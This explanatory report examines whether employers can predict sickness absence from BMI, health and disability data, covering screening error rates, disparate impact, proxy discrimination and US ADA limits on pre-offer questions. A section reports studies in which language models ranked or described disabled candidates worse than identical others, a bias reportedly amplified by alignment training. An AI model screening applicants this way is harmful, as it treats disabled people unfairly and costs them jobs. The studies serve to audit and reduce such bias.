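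BMI ranked 38th of the 58 predictors by how strongly the network responded to each. Jayme and colleagues also shuffled the BMI values in their test data, which gave 905 records a different BMI. The predicted level of absence changed for only 50 of them, and 19 of those changes (38%) went in the expected direction, with a higher BMI leading to more predicted absence. For smoking, 80% of the changes went in the expected direction.

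As with the courier data, an employer wouldn't have many of these predictors for an applicant. The working-hour patterns in the Finnish model, for example, require at least 150 working days at the hospital. An applicant could answer the health questions, if the law allowed an employer to ask them, but would have a reason to describe their health as good. The workers in the study were answering researchers and had no job at stake. Self-rated health, which was among the strongest predictors, is also one of the easiest to misreport.

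### How many good workers a screen rejects

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 100 would often be absent if hired. A moderately accurate screen catches 60% of those 100 (60 people) and wrongly flags 20% of the other 900 (180 people).

| | Would often be absent | Would attend well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| Passed | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

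Of the 240 people the employer rejects, 180 (75%) would have attended well. The screen rejects only one in five good attenders, but good attenders outnumber frequent absentees by nine to one, so they make up most of the rejections. If 300 of the 1,000 applicants were frequent absentees instead of 100, the same screen would reject 180 of them and 140 good attenders, so 44% of the rejections would be mistakes.

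Real models can be compared in the same way. Nyberg and colleagues report results for two thresholds, flagging everyone with a predicted risk of at least 5% or at least 20%. They also report how many workers with and without a long absence had obesity, which is enough to calculate how a screen that flagged everyone with a BMI of 30 or more would have performed. *Joint contribution of body mass index and psychological distress* (Kalima, Lallukka and colleagues, 2026) allows the same calculation. The study followed 3,966 City of Helsinki employees under 40 for an average of two years. Its outcome, an absence of eight days or more, was much more common than the long absences in Nyberg and colleagues' study.

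| Screen | Absentees caught | Others wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong | Absentees in the whole group, then among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative example | 60% | 20% | 75% | 10%, then 5.3% |
| Nyberg and colleagues, all predictors, 5% threshold | 75% | 34% | 88% | 5.9%, then 2.3% |
| Nyberg and colleagues, all predictors, 20% threshold | 27% | 3.5% | 68% | 5.9%, then 4.6% |
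| Nyberg and colleagues, BMI of 30 or more | 22% | 15% | 92% | 5.9%, then 5.5% |
| Kalima and colleagues, BMI of 30 or more | 21% | 12% | 59% | 29%, then 27% |

BMI predicts absence poorly in both workforces. Among the hospital staff, an employer who flagged everyone with obesity would be wrong about 92% of them, compared with 94% of people flagged at random. In Helsinki, 340 of the 580 employees with obesity had no long absence. Screening for obesity would also have missed 916 of the 1,156 employees who did have one.

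Raising the threshold reduces the number of good workers rejected, but most of the applicants who will be absent then pass too. Nyberg and colleagues conclude that their models suit "inexpensive interventions with no negative side effects", because a mistaken flag then does little harm. *External validation of two prediction models identifying employees at risk*, which tests two earlier models, cites randomised trials in which preventive consultations reduced sick days among high-risk employees. A mistaken flag does more harm in hiring, where a healthy applicant loses the job instead of spending an hour at a consultation.

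### What the employer gains

An employer could fairly answer that a weak predictor can still save money on average across many hires, even if it is wrong about some people. In the illustrative example, screening reduces the share of frequent absentees from 10% of applicants to 5.3% of those who pass, so an employer filling 100 jobs would expect to hire about five frequent absentees instead of ten. If it has plenty of good applicants, wrongly rejecting 180 people costs it almost nothing.

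The costs an employer wants to avoid are real. Shinde and colleagues estimate that an employee with a BMI of 40 or more costs $1,780 a year more in absence, disability and workers' compensation than one of normal weight, or about 3.5% of a year's pay at the median wage they used. Absence accounts for $1,036 of this and short-term disability for $611, and the rest is long-term disability and workers' compensation. A small firm might also struggle to cover the work when one person is away for three months.

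But the case is much weaker for most of the people a BMI screen would reject. At a BMI of 30 to 35, the adjusted difference is about 18 hours a year, a little over two working days, worth roughly $450 at the same wage. In the two workforces in the table, rejecting everyone with obesity would lower the share of long-term absentees by 0.4 and 2 percentage points. The large gain in the table depends on the full set of predictors, which an employer can't get for applicants.

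Attendance also doesn't measure performance. In the Swiss study, people with back pain rated how much of their workload they managed on days when their health held them back. Those with obesity averaged 7.4 out of 10 and those who were overweight averaged 7.9, with individual answers ranging from 3 to 10. The sample is too small to support a hiring rule and has no comparison group of normal weight. Height has even less support as a predictor of absence, because neither the Dutch model nor the Finnish hospital model uses it except as part of BMI.

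### Who falls on the wrong side of a BMI of 30

According to the CDC's *Obesity and Severe Obesity Prevalence in Adults*, 40.3% of US adults had obesity between August 2021 and August 2023, so a BMI cut-off of 30 would reject about two in five adults. The rate was highest at ages 40 to 59 and lowest among people with at least a bachelor's degree, so the cut-off would reject middle-aged applicants and those without a bachelor's degree more often than others.

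Men and women have similar obesity rates. Medical Economics' *In the last decade, age-adjusted prevalence of severe obesity increased* gives a rate of 39.2% for men, which implies a rate of about 41% for women. If applicants resembled the adult population, 60.8% of men and about 59% of women would pass the screen. The impact ratio would be 0.97, so the screen would easily pass the four-fifths test for sex.

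It would probably fail for race. HMP Global Learning Network's *NHANES Data Highlight Growing Severe Obesity Burden in US Adults* reports from the same federal survey that 52.1% of non-Hispanic Black adults had obesity, so 47.9% would pass. The pass rate for all adults is 59.7%, which already gives a ratio of 0.80. But the test compares each group with the group that has the highest pass rate, not with the overall average. If Black adults are about 12% of the population, everyone else passes at an average rate of

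(59.7 − 0.12 × 47.9) ÷ 0.88 = 61.3%

At least one other group must pass at that rate or higher, so the ratio for Black applicants is at most 47.9 ÷ 61.3, or 0.78. The ratio that counts is the one among an employer's own applicants, who may differ from the national population.

The effect on disabled applicants is harder to see in these ratios. The CDC's *Disability and Obesity* lists people with mobility limitations and people with intellectual or learning disabilities among those at greatest risk of obesity. Suppose 40% of disabled applicants and 30% of other applicants have a BMI of 30 or more, and an employer rejects them all. Then 60% of disabled applicants and 70% of the others pass, and the ratio is 60 ÷ 70, or 0.86. That is above 0.8, so the four-fifths test, if applied to disability, would not flag a problem, even though the employer would reject 80 out of 200 disabled applicants.

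The overall ratio also combines people with different disabilities. A deaf applicant may be no more likely than anyone else to have obesity, while an applicant who can't walk far, or who takes a drug that causes weight gain, may be much more likely to have it. If 55% of the applicants with mobility limitations had a BMI of 30 or more, 45% of them would pass, and their ratio would be 45 ÷ 70, or 0.64. The overall ratio would not show this, because other disabled applicants would pass more often.

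Official figures on smoking, another predictor in some absence models, show the same pattern. The University of New Hampshire's *2023 Annual Disability Statistics Compendium* reports that 20.0% of US adults with disabilities smoked in 2021, compared with 10.9% of those without. Under a rule against hiring smokers, 80.0% of disabled adults and 89.1% of other adults would pass. The ratio of these pass rates is 0.90, although disabled people would be almost twice as likely to fail.

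### What an absence record measures

Whether a worker has a long absence depends partly on the job, although the calculations so far have treated it as a fact about the worker. Nyberg and colleagues point out that sickness absence depends on the rules for sick leave, the nature of the work, and how far the workplace will accommodate a disability. One of the strongest predictors in their model was the rate of long absence in the worker's unit, for which no applicant can be responsible.

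Other studies also link physically heavy work to absence. In Helsinki, 35% of employees with physically strenuous work had a long absence, compared with 26% of the rest. In the Dutch model, a heavy physical workload adds 0.29 to the score. For the 50-year-old woman with 11 to 27 sick days last year, a heavy job would raise her predicted risk from 9.6% to 12.5%, with no change in her health.

Absence can differ even more between whole workforces. *Lifestyle factors and risk of sickness absence from work* (Virtanen, Ervasti and colleagues, 2018) combined records for 74,296 people in Britain, France and Finland. Absence for muscle, bone and joint disease averaged 8.6 days a year among Finnish public employees, 2.5 among French gas and electricity workers, and 0.9 among London civil servants. Differences in age, sex, sick pay and record-keeping must explain some of this tenfold range, but it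 is far wider than the difference between people with and without obesity.

Body size may also partly be a proxy for social position and the kind of work that goes with it. After adjusting only for age and sex, Virtanen and colleagues found that people with obesity had 2.12 times as many days absent with these disorders as people of normal weight. Adjusting for socioeconomic status as well reduced the ratio to 1.86, removing nearly a quarter of the excess. They caution that observational data can't determine the nature of the association.

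A model trained on such records can carry a former barrier into a new hiring decision. Imagine a company with two warehouses, using invented numbers. One provides lifting aids, and its 10 workers with back disorders miss an average of 4 days a year. The other provides none, and its 50 workers with back disorders miss an average of 14. A model that has the diagnosis but not the warehouse will learn the combined average:

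(10 × 4 + 50 × 14) ÷ 60 = 12.3 days

A woman with a back disorder applies to the warehouse with the lifting aids. If the company's cut-off is 10 days, the model rejects her, even though people like her miss 4 days a year there. Most of her score comes from the other warehouse's failure to provide equipment. Adding the warehouse as a predictor could help, but only if enough disabled people had worked in each warehouse for the model to estimate the difference.

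The error can also persist, because once the company stops hiring people with back disorders, it collects no new records of their attendance when they have lifting aids. Retraining the model on the people it did hire won't correct the estimate. To get the missing data, the company would have to hire some of the applicants the model scores low, give them the equipment they need, and record their attendance.

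## Does deleting the health columns remove the discrimination?

An employer worried about these errors might delete diagnoses, weight and BMI from its records and retrain the model. The new model can't use a diagnosis directly, but it can use other things that people with that diagnosis tend to have in common. Predictors that carry information about a characteristic the model was not given are called proxies. How much discrimination remains depends on which proxies are left in the data and how strongly the deleted characteristic predicts the outcome.

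### How a model rebuilds a deleted column

Suppose a company has records on 1,200 past workers. The 200 who had a chronic illness missed an average of 20 days a year, and the other 1,000 missed an average of 5. The company deletes the illness column but keeps three others, which record whether the worker once had a gap of a year or more between jobs, was slow on a timed test, and lived within 5 km of work.

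In this invented workforce, all three signs are more common among the ill workers. Half of them had a gap, compared with 10% of the others. The figures for a slow test are 40% and 10%, and for a short commute 60% and 30%. There are ordinary reasons for this: illness kept some people out of work, some needed extra time to read the test, and some can't travel far. Assume that within each group the signs are unrelated to one another and to absence. The number of workers with all three signs is then

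ill workers: 200 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 24

other workers: 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3

So 24 of these 27 people were ill, and their average absence was 18.3 days. The same calculation for every combination gives this table:

| Signs | Ill workers | Other workers | Share who were ill | Average days absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 24 | 3 | 89% | 18.3 |
| Two | 76 | 61 | 55% | 13.3 |
| One | 76 | 369 | 17% | 7.6 |
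| None | 24 | 567 | 4% | 5.6 |

A model trained on the three remaining columns will reproduce the last column of the table. If applicants resemble the past workers and the cut-off is 10 days, the company will reject everyone with two or more signs, which means 50% of the ill applicants and 6.4% of the others. With the illness column, it would have rejected all the ill applicants and nobody else. Deleting the column therefore prevents the rejection of half of the ill applicants but leads the company to reject 64 people who were never ill.

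The company could also delete the data on employment gaps, the most obvious proxy. The model would then reject only applicants who were slow on the test and live nearby, which is 24% of ill applicants and 3% of the others. It would reject far fewer people, but ill applicants would still be eight times as likely as the others to be rejected, about the same ratio as before.

### Prince and Schwarcz's argument

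Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that proxy discrimination is close to unavoidable under certain conditions. They define it more narrowly than disparate impact. A neutral-looking rule must harm a protected group and be useful to the firm at least partly because it harms that group. The firm need not intend this or know about it.

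Their example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants. These variants raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to carry the variants, so the insurer is discriminating by proxy on genetic information. It probably isn't discriminating by proxy on race, even though most of the people it harms are Black, because race isn't what makes membership predictive.

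This suggests testing a neutral predictor by putting the protected characteristic back into the model and checking whether the predictor still improves the predictions. In the invented workforce, ill workers miss an average of 20 days whether or not they had a gap between jobs. Once the model includes illness, the gap adds no predictive power, so it was purely a proxy for illness.

The argument depends on whether a characteristic is "directly predictive", meaning that no neutral data available to the model captures its predictive power better. A characteristic can be directly predictive because it causes the outcome. The gene for Huntington's disease is a clear example, and a model without the test result could use visits to a support group's website as a proxy. A characteristic can also be directly predictive because the real cause is hard to measure. Young women make fewer car insurance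 claims than young men partly because they drive more carefully, and insurers have had little data on how carefully people drive. In both situations, Prince and Schwarcz consider proxy discrimination by a machine-learning model "virtually inevitable", even if the obvious proxies are banned, because the model will use less obvious ones.

The argument fails if the characteristic has no link to the outcome. If deaf workers miss no more work than anyone else, a model that predicts absence gains nothing by identifying them. (A telephone interview could still exclude them, but that would be disparate impact without a proxy.)

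Proxies for a deleted trait become much less useful when a model has better data. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a job that requires height. A model without height or sex might use applicants' Netflix viewing to infer their sex, because men are taller on average, but that inference would add nothing once the model had their heights. If a back disorder matters only because some people who have one can't lift 20 kg, the result of a lifting test would likewise make the diagnosis redundant. Absence from work is a harder case because illness itself causes it, and no measure of skill will capture that.

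The word "inevitable" also assumes plenty of data and a characteristic worth rebuilding, and BMI may not be one. In the Finnish data described earlier, weight group accounted for about 1.3% of the variation in days absent. If a proxy has a correlation of 0.5 with weight group and no other connection to absence, it accounts for

0.5² × 1.3% = 0.3%

In records on 1,000 workers, an effect of that size is hard to tell from chance. A model that predicts absence is therefore more likely to infer a serious chronic illness than a BMI of 31 from the other columns.

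Prince and Schwarcz's possible remedies include statistical models that isolate the predictive power of the neutral variables. One way of building such a model is to train it with the illness column and then, when scoring applicants, give everyone the average value for illness. In the invented workforce, one worker in six was ill, so every applicant would get the same score:

5 + 15 × 1/6 = 7.5 days

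The gap, the slow test and the short commute no longer affect anyone's score. But this repair requires health data on the company's past workers, so an employer that deleted the column to be safe no longer has the data it needs. A later law article, *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, suggests that lawmakers could instead cap a variable's proxy power. Enforcing a cap would also require data on the protected characteristic.

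### Estimating body size from a photograph

A model can also estimate a missing measurement from material that applicants supply for another purpose, such as a profile picture or a video interview. (Whether that counts as asking about health is a separate legal question, as are the European rules on inferred health data.)

In *Digital Scale*, Manichand, Deuber and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate BMI from smartphone photographs taken by members of a weight-loss programme. They started with 84,963 images of 25,353 people, each with a reported height and weight, and removed about 16% of the images because of poor framing or unusual postures. The average error was 7.9% of the true BMI for people outside the training data. On a different collection of photographs it was 13%, falling to 8.56% after further training on part of that collection.

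For someone who is 5 feet 8 inches tall with a BMI of 30, an error of 7.9% is 2.4 points, or about 16 pounds, and an error of 13% is 3.9 points, or about 26 pounds. A difference of three pounds moved the person in the CDC's example out of the obese category, so the model would misclassify many people near the cutoff. It would be much better at distinguishing a BMI of 22 from one of 40.

Those photographs show the whole body from the front, but an employer is more likely to have a picture of a face. Manichand and colleagues cite an earlier model with an average error of 2.3 BMI points on celebrities' faces. Borets and Botman (2026), in *MeFEm*, call predicting BMI from faces "notoriously difficult". They put the error of the best face models at 2 to 5 points on particular datasets and warn that the models perform significantly worse on new kinds of images.

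Both studies concern health care. Manichand and colleagues built a phone app for tracking weight, and Borets and Botman want to support medical screening. Neither study tested a hiring product, so they show that estimating applicants' BMI is technically possible but don't show that any employer does it.

Image models may respond to body size without estimating anyone's BMI. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024) compared how models that describe pictures in text described people of different body types. One model's words for obese people included "lazy" and "unprofessional", and another's included "unmotivated". In most cases, numerical ratings did not differ meaningfully between the groups compared, but they differed clearly between skinny and obese people. These were general descriptions of pictures, not decisions about job applicants.

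### Language models and applicants who mention a disability

The evidence is more direct for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Recruitment websites recommend using these models to rank résumés. A résumé has no health column to delete, but it may mention a scholarship for blind students or membership of an association for autistic people.

In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this with GPT-4, then a leading model. They made six longer versions of a computer science graduate student's CV. Each added a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel talk and a student membership, all connected with disability. They asked GPT-4 ten times to rank each longer CV against the original for a research job at a software company. The longer CV should have come first every time,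 since it had everything in the original and more.

It came first in 15 of 60 trials. That rose to 37 when the researchers used a customised version of GPT-4 instructed to avoid bias against disabled people and to apply principles of disability justice.

| Disability mentioned in the CV | Ranked first by GPT-4 (of 10) | Ranked first with the added instructions (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Not specified | 5 | 10 |
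| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |

Extra awards unrelated to disability did not lower the ranking, which suggests that GPT-4 was responding to disability and not just to a longer CV. Its written explanations also suggest this. In one, GPT-4 described the research of the candidate with cerebral palsy as narrower, although both CVs listed the same research.

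The overall result is far from what chance would produce, but the differences between disabilities are less certain. If every version had a 25% chance of coming first, a given version would score zero out of ten about 6% of the time. The study also used only one person's CV and one job.

In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (2025), Kamruzzaman and Kim tested five smaller models, including GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, on 16 occupations. Each model chose between three candidates with the same name, gender, race and qualifications. One had answered yes to a standard question about disability, one had answered no, and one had declined to answer. Every model chose the candidate without a disability most often. Llama 3.2 and Mistral more often chose candidates who declined to answer than those who answered yes, while GPT-4o-mini did the reverse.

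Kamruzzaman and Kim show the selection rates only in a chart, but their test statistics allow a rough estimate. If each model made about 102,000 choices and the test compared them with an even three-way split (33% each), the models chose the candidate who answered "no" between 70% and 74% of the time.

That is a very large effect, but the study design magnifies it, because even a slight preference can decide every choice between otherwise identical candidates. The result shows how consistently the models preferred applicants without a disability. It does not measure how much better qualified a disabled applicant would need to be to overcome that preference.

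In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) had 29 AI models choose between paired candidates who differed in education, experience and skills as well as disability. Each model judged 70,800 pairs across 177 occupations, and the researchers estimated how much each difference affected the choice. The 20 models trained to follow instructions chose candidates who reported a disability 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates, roughly the effect of having half a year less education. Given two equally qualified candidates, these models would choose the one who reported a disability about 48.4% of the time.

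The penalty varied between models, and some slightly favoured disabled candidates, so an employer can't assume that the average applies to the model it uses. Later versions have since replaced the newest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study also used only a general disability label, so it may have missed larger penalties for particular conditions. In Glazko and colleagues' test, GPT-4 treated an unspecified disability better than autism or deafness.

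Wang and colleagues traced part of the problem to alignment, the training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. The disability penalty was 152% larger after alignment than before it, and the models' preference for female and Black candidates also increased. The researchers looked for a reason in the training data of Olmo 3, a model family whose data are public. In the safety part of those data, conversations supporting equal standing for disabled people were 34% rarer than similar conversations about gender and 40% rarer than those about race. This fits the results, but the researchers did not retrain a model on more balanced data to see whether the penalty shrank.

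Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ABLEIST*, studied what models write about disabled candidates rather than which candidates they choose. Six models produced 2,820 conversations in which two hiring managers discuss a candidate for a teaching or software job. Nearly all the conversations about disabled candidates (99.7%) contained at least one of eight kinds of harmful language, such as doubting a blind teacher's ability to monitor pupils. Disabled candidates faced up to 58 times as much of this language as candidates with no stated identity. That ratio is less informative than it seems, because a conversation that never mentions disability is unlikely to contain stereotypes about it. Two widely used moderation tools flagged none of this language, so the researchers trained a small open model to detect it.

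Deleting information would help in some of these cases but not in others. Kamruzzaman and Kim's candidates differed only in their answer to the disability question, so the model would have no basis for discriminating between them if the employer withheld that answer. Glazko and colleagues' candidate could remove the disability from the CV only by also removing the award, the scholarship and the talk.

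Instructions are not a dependable substitute. They helped in Glazko and colleagues' study, though not for depression. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the job and the company. That study concerned race and gender, so the result may not carry over to disability, but it is a reason to test a fix under the conditions in which an employer will use it.

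Any change to a résumé can affect the result, whether or not it concerns disability. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) found that even the models best at identifying strong candidates reversed a large fraction of their decisions when the same qualifications were reworded. An audit that adds a line about disability therefore needs a comparison version with an equally long line about something else. An audit can also miss real bias. According to *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), studies of bias in résumé screening rarely confirm that their method could detect bias, so a finding of no bias may only mean that the test was too weak.

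### How human recruiters treat similar applications

A biased model may still be an improvement if it replaces a more biased recruiter. The best evidence on recruiters comes from correspondence experiments, in which researchers send employers matched applications that differ in one characteristic and count the replies. Wang and colleagues take their benchmark from a 2023 meta-analysis by Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, which covers 169 such experiments. In that meta-analysis, applicants with a disability received 41% fewer positive responses than matched applicants without one (confidence interval 34% to 47%). A 2018 experiment by Ameri and colleagues found a smaller gap of 26%.

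On these figures, the average language model penalises disability much less than human employers do. But the comparison is loose, because the employers were filling real vacancies and could ignore an application altogether, while the models had to pick one of two invented candidates. Human discrimination also varies between employers, so a rejected applicant can try elsewhere. If many employers use the same model, even a small penalty could reduce an applicant's chances at all of them.

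Evidence on body weight comes largely from simulated hiring. Science in Poland's *Slim candidates win out in hiring decisions, even with identical qualifications* describes a Polish experiment in which participants chose between candidates with identical education, qualifications and work histories. For management jobs, 82.1% chose the slimmer of two women and 80.6% the slimmer of two men, according to Polskie Radio's *Study finds strong weight bias in Polish hiring decisions* (2026). Because the candidates were otherwise equal, these percentages, like Kamruzzaman and Kim's results, don't show whether an extra year of experience would change the choice.

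One reason for the preference may be a belief about ability. *Obesity Discrimination in the Recruitment Process* (Flint, Čadek and colleagues, 2016) cites evidence that people see those with obesity as having less leadership potential. The closest evidence from the correspondence experiments concerns looks in general. Keita and colleagues report that the 2023 meta-analysis found discrimination against less attractive candidates at least as severe as discrimination by ethnicity. Attractiveness covers much more than weight, so this finding can't be used to estimate discrimination against people with obesity.

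Evidence from real careers is less clear-cut. Dolan (2026), in *Excess body mass does not inherently reduce employment chances in Australia*, reports on a study of long-term Australian data that found no consistent sign of widespread hiring discrimination by weight after adjusting for employment history. This is evidence against a large, general effect in Australia. But employment history may itself be a proxy for weight. If employers rejected someone because of weight five years ago, the resulting gap is part of that person's history, and adjusting for it would hide some of the earlier discrimination.

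### Why disability bias is hard to measure

Many disabled applicants don't disclose their disability, and Kamruzzaman and Kim's results suggest that they have good reason to be cautious. But this makes it hard for an employer to check its screen for bias. Suppose 200 of an employer's 2,000 applicants are disabled but only 50 disclose it, and the screen passes 40% of disabled applicants and 50% of the rest. About 20 of the 50 who disclosed will pass. A fair screen that passed half of all applicants would pass between 18 and 32 of those 50 about 97% of the time, so 20 passes wouldn't show bias. If all 200 had disclosed, about 80 would have passed, and a fair screen would pass that few less than once in 300 tries.

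The people who disclose may also differ from those who don't. Some have a disability that an interviewer would notice anyway, and others may feel secure enough in their qualifications to take the risk. The 150 who don't disclose are counted in the comparison group, which makes the gap look slightly smaller than it is.

Treating all disabled people as one group can hide a problem that affects only some of them, as with the BMI cut-off, but separating them by disability leaves small groups. If the 50 people who disclosed were spread evenly over five kinds of disability, the employer would have ten people in each group, the same number as in each of Glazko and colleagues' comparisons. Many people also have more than one disability, or one that varies from week to week, and don't fit easily into any one group.

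Asking every applicant about disability would conflict with US limits on questions before a job offer. Prince and Schwarcz propose that anti-discrimination law allow, and perhaps require, firms that use predictive models to collect data on protected characteristics, so that firms and regulators can test for proxies. For disability, that would mean asking applicants to trust the employer with information that could lead it to reject them.

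Audits with invented résumés avoid this problem, because the researchers decide who is disabled and can create as many applicants as they like. But these audits test only the model, so they miss applicants who give up halfway through an online form that doesn't work with a screen reader.

A company that sells a test to many employers can pool their applicants. Glazko and colleagues summarise a 2023 study that did this for an interactive hiring assessment in use, with data on 400,000 people. The researchers compared applicants who had used accommodations for colour blindness, dyslexia or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) with those who had not. They found that the methods for reducing disparate impact worked. This is better evidence about a real product than any résumé audit, and the researchers did not have to ask about disability separately. But the study covers only three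 conditions, and only people with those conditions who used an accommodation.

*Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) points out that applicants may not notice when or how an opaque hiring system puts them at a disadvantage, which makes it difficult to request an accommodation. A disabled applicant who doesn't know that response times affect the score has no reason to ask for extra time. A study that uses accommodations to identify disabled applicants would count that person as not disabled.

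## What may a US employer ask, measure or obtain before a job offer?

Before making a job offer, a US employer may not conduct a medical examination or "make inquiries of a job applicant" about whether the person has a disability, or about its nature or severity (ADA, 42 U.S.C. § 12112(d)(2)). It may ask whether the applicant can do the job. The restriction applies whether the employer wants the information to check its screen for bias or to turn disabled applicants away.

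The rule doesn't define "inquiry" or "medical examination". The fullest official account of both is the EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance* (1995) on questions and examinations before employment. It traces the rule to application forms that used to ask about illnesses alongside education and references. Rejected applicants could not tell whether the reason was a disability, a lack of experience or a bad reference, so Congress made employers judge the non-medical qualifications first. If an employer then makes an offer and withdraws it after a medical check, the applicant can tell that the medical result was probably the reason.

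According to the EEOC, an employer may not ask health questions before a job offer, even if nobody reads the answers until afterwards. An online application form therefore may not collect health information and hide it from recruiters until after the offer.

The offer must also be real, which means the employer has already evaluated all the non-medical information it could reasonably have obtained. An employer could not send automatic "offers" to 1,000 applicants just so that it could ask them medical questions. It may make more offers than it has vacancies if it can show that it needs to. For example, a police department might make 50 offers for 25 places because it expects about half to fall through. After a real offer, the employer may ask about health if it asks everyone entering the same kind of job, but other limits apply if it then withdraws the offer.

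### Questions and examinations

The EEOC defines a disability-related question as one that is likely to elicit information about a disability. A question does not count if it has many possible answers and only some of them would contain such information. An interviewer may therefore ask an applicant how she broke her leg, but not whether she expects it to heal normally. Nor may the interviewer ask about current medication or past workers' compensation claims.

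Which physical abilities an employer may ask about depends on the job. The EEOC (2001) advised that an employer may ask applicants before an offer whether they can both sit and stand through a shift of 8 to 12 hours, but only if the job involves both. This advice came in a staff letter, which is not an official opinion of the Commission.

A medical examination is a procedure or test that seeks information about a person's physical or mental impairments or health. The EEOC lists eight factors for recognising one:

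- whether a health professional, or someone with training from one, gives the test
- whether such a person interprets the results
- whether the purpose of the test's design is to reveal an impairment or the state of someone's health
- whether the employer is trying to find out about the applicant's health or impairments
- whether the test is invasive, for example by drawing blood
- whether it measures how well the applicant performs a task or how the applicant's body responds to it
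- whether it normally takes place in a medical setting
- whether it uses medical equipment

One factor can be enough to make a test a medical examination. An employer may ask applicants to carry a thirty-pound box for twenty feet, but if it takes their blood pressure afterwards, the test becomes a medical examination. By the same reasoning, using software to estimate applicants' heart rates during a video interview would probably be a medical examination.

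### Whether the 1995 guidance still stands

The EEOC's 1995 guidance remains in effect until the agency rescinds or replaces it, and it was still on the agency's website in August 2026. The agency has been withdrawing other guidance. The EEOC (2026) announced that it had voted 2–1 on January 22 to rescind its guidance on workplace harassment, and on October 28 it voted to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records. But there was no sign of a similar vote on the 1995 guidance by early December 2026.

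Rescinding the EEOC's guidance would not lift the ban on medical questions, because the ban is in the statute. Courts also treat EEOC guidance as informed advice they are free to reject. Employers would lose some useful certainty, though, including the EEOC's assurance that they may ask about total absences. A separate EEOC document, the *Appendix to 29 CFR Part 1630*, addresses some of the same questions. It allows an employer to state a job's attendance requirements and ask whether the applicant can meet them, but not to ask how often the applicant will need leave for treatment.

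The guidance also predates the ADA Amendments Act, which took effect on January 1, 2009, and broadened the definition of disability. More questions are therefore now likely to elicit information about a disability. In another staff letter, the EEOC (2002) advised that "Do you have any allergies?" was not a disability-related question. An employer would be unwise to rely on that advice without checking it against the broader definition.

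### The fields of an absence model

Many of the predictors in an absence model would need a question or a measurement before an employer could use them on an applicant.

| Field | May the employer ask or measure before an offer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis code | No | It identifies a condition that may be a disability |
| Days off sick last year | No | The number relates directly to the severity of an impairment |
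| Total days absent last year | Yes | People miss work for many reasons besides disability |
| Whether the applicant drinks alcohol | Yes | The answer does not reveal alcoholism, which is a disability |
| How much the applicant drinks | No | The answer is likely to reveal alcoholism |
| Height, on the applicant's word | Unsettled | The EEOC advises against asking unless it is job-related, but does not classify the question under the ADA |
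| Weight, on the applicant's word | Unsettled | As for height, with a closer link to health |
| BMI, on the applicant's word | Unsettled | As for weight, but BMI has fewer uses unrelated to health |
| Height, weight or BMI, if the employer takes the measurement | Probably not, if the aim is to predict illness | The employer is seeking information about health |

The rule in the first row still applies when an employer gives applicants a list of answers to choose from. The Appendix bars application forms that list potentially disabling conditions for applicants to tick. The web form that Nath and colleagues designed asks for a reason for absence, and most of the options are categories of disease. If applicants filled it in themselves, it would be very close to the kind of list the EEOC describes. A manager who asked an applicant the same question aloud and then selected the answer on the form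 would also be making a disability-related inquiry.

For anyone building a model, the most important distinction is between sick days and total days absent. The EEOC does not consider the total likely to elicit information about a disability, because an applicant who missed 20 days may have been ill but may also have had trouble with childcare. The answer to "How many days were you sick?" counts only days of illness.

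An employer can still learn a good deal from the lawful question about absences. In an invented example, 200 of 1,200 applicants have a chronic illness, and 60% of them missed more than ten days of work last year, compared with 10% of everyone else. Then 120 ill applicants and 100 others would report more than ten days, so an applicant who gave that answer would have a 55% chance of being ill, up from 17% before the question. The EEOC's distinction depends on the kind of question, regardless of how well the answer predicts illness in a particular group.

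An employer could also try to calculate an applicant's sick days, which it may not ask about, from the answers to permitted questions. The EEOC allows an employer to ask how many Mondays or Fridays an applicant missed last year, apart from approved vacation, because the question is meant to detect abuse of leave. A longer form might ask for total days away (24), vacation (15), days lost to childcare (3) and jury service (1). Subtraction leaves 5 days, most of them probably sick days. Each question might be acceptable alone, but together the answers give the employer an estimate of the sick-day count. The guidance doesn't discuss this case, but a court that applied the "likely to elicit" test to the whole form would have good reason to find a violation.

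This distinction limits how accurate a lawful model can be. In the Dutch study described earlier, having between 11 and 27 sick days in the previous year raised one worker's predicted risk of a long absence from 2.7% to 9.6%. A US employer can't ask applicants how many sick days they took. It could use total absence instead, but it would have to retrain the model, because someone who missed 20 days to care for a sick child doesn't have the same risk as someone who was ill for 20 days.

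Applicants sometimes disclose medical information in answer to a lawful question. For example, an applicant asked about her total absences might write that she missed 30 days for cancer treatment. The question is still lawful, but the EEOC's position is that the employer can't reject her because of a disability unless the reason is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If a form needs only the number of days, a numeric field is better than a free-text box, where people are likely to explain their absences.

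### Height, weight and BMI

The EEOC's *Pre-Employment Inquiries and Height & Weight* advises employers to avoid questions about height and weight unless they are job-related, because height and weight requirements tend to exclude some protected groups and because some states and cities prohibit discrimination on these grounds. It doesn't discuss whether such questions count as disability-related inquiries under the ADA.

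There is a reasonable argument that questions about height and weight are not disability-related. Everyone has a height and a weight, and most answers reveal no disability. On this view, such questions resemble one about total absences, because only a few possible answers would contain medical information.

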